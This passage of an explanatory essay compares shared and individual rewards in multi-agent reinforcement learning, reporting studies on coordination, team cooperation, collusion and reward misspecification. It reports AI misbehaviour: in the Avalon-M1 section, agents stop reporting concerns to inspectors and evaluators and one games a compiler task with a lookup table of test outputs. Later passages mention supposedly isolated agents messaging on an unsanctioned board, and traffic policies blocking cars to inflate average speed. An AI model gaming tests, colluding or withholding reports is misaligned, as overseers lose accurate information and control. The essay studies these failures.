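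*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents, red and blue, that must go to different squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the opposite. If the red agent from the first pair meets the blue agent from the second, both go up.

A common remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with a copy of itself and changed the environment in every episode. They used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food, and wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Agents can succeed in a fixed kitchen by memorising a sequence of moves, but when the kitchen keeps changing, they have to learn more general behaviour, such as keeping out of each other's way.

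This method and its rivals each trained for three billion steps, and separately trained agents then worked together in 100 new kitchens. This method's agents could cooperate there, while FCP and E3T, two rival methods designed for cooperating with new partners, scored zero in every kitchen. Each of those two had learned in only one kitchen, so the comparison mostly tested how well agents handled unfamiliar kitchens.

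A test with 80 people was more favourable to the rival methods, because their agents had trained in the two kitchens it used. The new method's agents had not trained in either kitchen, but they still scored higher with human partners than FCP's agents did. E3T's agents scored higher still, but people preferred working with the new method's agents, which also collided with their human partners least often.

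These agents shared a reward throughout, so the improvement came from varied training rather than a different objective. The experiments also involved only two agents at a time. In a group of hundreds, an agent might have to fit in with several conventions at once.

### Inside and outside the group

A shared reward gives agents a reason to help everyone who shares it. When two teams compete, it can also give agents a reason to harm the other team. In Lux, for example, the scaled final score made stopping an opponent from building a city tile worth as much as building one, and workers cooperated to close off part of the map.

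When teams aren't competing, agents that share rewards within their team can learn to cooperate with outsiders too. Radke and colleagues divided 25 agents into five teams and paired them at random for rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent can give up 1 unit of reward so that its partner gains 5. Each agent knew its partner's team. Agents with individual rewards quickly learned never to cooperate. Agents that shared rewards within their team learned to cooperate with teammates, as expected, but almost all also cooperated with outsiders.

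This generosity toward outsiders is surprising, because a team gains a net 4 when an agent helps a teammate but loses 1 when it helps an outsider. Radke and colleagues suggest it arises because team rewards vary less and playing with teammates strongly reinforces cooperation in general. However, cooperation fell when the loss from helping was 3 instead of 1, so the effect is too fragile for designers to rely on.

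*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger model. It describes a language-model organisation, with a chief executive and hired specialists, trained on a collective reward. During training, the share of organisations in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The researchers also tested versions from different points in training on games not used in training.

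In one game, agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight players. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 of training to about 2% around step 150, then rose to 10–12% near the end. But the agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent this way or gave them to their own team, and the common pool never received more than 1% of tokens.

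The agents also became less willing to depend on one another. In a version of the Stag Hunt that required six of eight players to cooperate, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In a game where players contributed to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what each player had, fell to 31% and ended at about half. When players could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed above 90%. Training on a collective reward therefore didn't make the agents generally willing to cooperate once rewards were individual again.

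Agents also reported less to people outside the organisation. In one scenario, agents could have taken control from a human committee. They never did, but the share of test runs in which any agent reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards. In a cyberattack scenario, reports to the evaluators fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then largely recovered.

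Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for it, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so any of these changes might have happened without the collective reward.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures between AI agents into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

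| Failure | Agents' objectives | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars pull over to different sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Cooperation | Agents use up a resource they all depend on |
| Collusion | Competing | Competition | Rival sellers' pricing programs cooperate |

They define conflict as any outcome that the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off, so it includes wasteful legal disputes as well as wars.

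A shared reward removes conflict within the group, but its agents can still miscoordinate. Hammond and colleagues list credit assignment among the causes of miscoordination, which they expect to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in both cases the agents' objectives work against the result people want.

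Sharing the reward would be worse in a market, because agents rewarded for several sellers' combined profit would have a direct incentive to keep prices high. Agents can also cooperate where their developers meant to prevent it. The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, but it doesn't show which training reward was responsible.

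### When the group's score is wrong

A mistake in the group's score can make all the agents learn the wrong behaviour, as with the air-traffic agents that ended congestion by blocking all flights. In one traffic simulation, a learning algorithm controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a controlled car learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. The cars behind it could not move, but those already on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic.

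Suppose ten cars average 20 metres per second when they take turns to merge. If one car stops, another gets stuck behind it and the other eight speed up to 30, the average rises to 24, although two cars never arrive. A car rewarded for its own speed would have no reason to stop. With the group's average as its reward, it learns to give up its own journey, much as agents with a shared reward learn to clean a river, but here the goal is wrong because it measures average speed and ignores whether every car arrives.

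An earlier traffic study, *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), describes a similar trick. Its policy blocked cars from entering the simulation on one route, which let cars on the other drive very fast. The blocked cars didn't count towards the score because they had not yet entered. The researchers had to engineer the reward again to stop this, adding penalties for stationary and very slow cars.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three mistakes of this kind. A score can give the right goals the wrong weights. It can measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of travel time. Or it can cover too little. If a city measures speeds only on its motorways, for example, a policy can improve the score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

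Language-model agents have found more elaborate tricks. One of Avalon-M1's training tasks was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. A working compiler was available for other steps of the task, and an agent ran it on the public test programs and saved the results in a lookup table. The designers had tried to prevent this by testing on altered programs, but they had changed only names and spacing, so the table matched all 518 altered programs. The agent's solution scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

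Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to the training tasks and their surrounding code during the run. A single agent could have built the same table, so the case doesn't show that collective rewards cause more cheating.

### What individual rewards make easier

Individual rewards are easier to inspect than shared ones. A designer can read MAgent's five battle rewards and see why a soldier might chase a wounded opponent. If an agent behaves badly, its reward record may show what training reinforced. Under a shared reward, every agent's record is the same, so the record alone doesn't show what each agent contributed. Attribution also matters outside training. Hammond and colleagues call for work on who is responsible for harms that no single AI system caused.

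Individual rewards also suit agents that serve different people. Suppose one agent negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. If both are rewarded for the combined gain of buyer and seller, the price doesn't affect either agent's reward, because every pound the buyer saves is a pound the seller loses. An agent rewarded only for the buyer's gain would serve the buyer better. Hammond and colleagues expect agents loyal to their users to cooperate in some respects and compete in others, as people do.

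Agents trained on a shared reward may be easy to exploit when they are mixed with agents trained on individual rewards. Guo and colleagues tested such mixed groups. In Harvest: Open, one selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns, because it took the last apples in a patch and nothing grew back. The cooperative agents had learned to hold back, which left more for the selfish one to take. In a version with two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do severe damage.

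Self-interested agents can also learn to share out unpopular work. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), Yaman, Leibo and colleagues added social norms to a population in which some necessary roles brought less reward than others. The agents' sanctions shifted rewards away from antisocial roles and towards useful ones with low rewards. The population learned to fill every critical role, although each agent still pursued its own reward.
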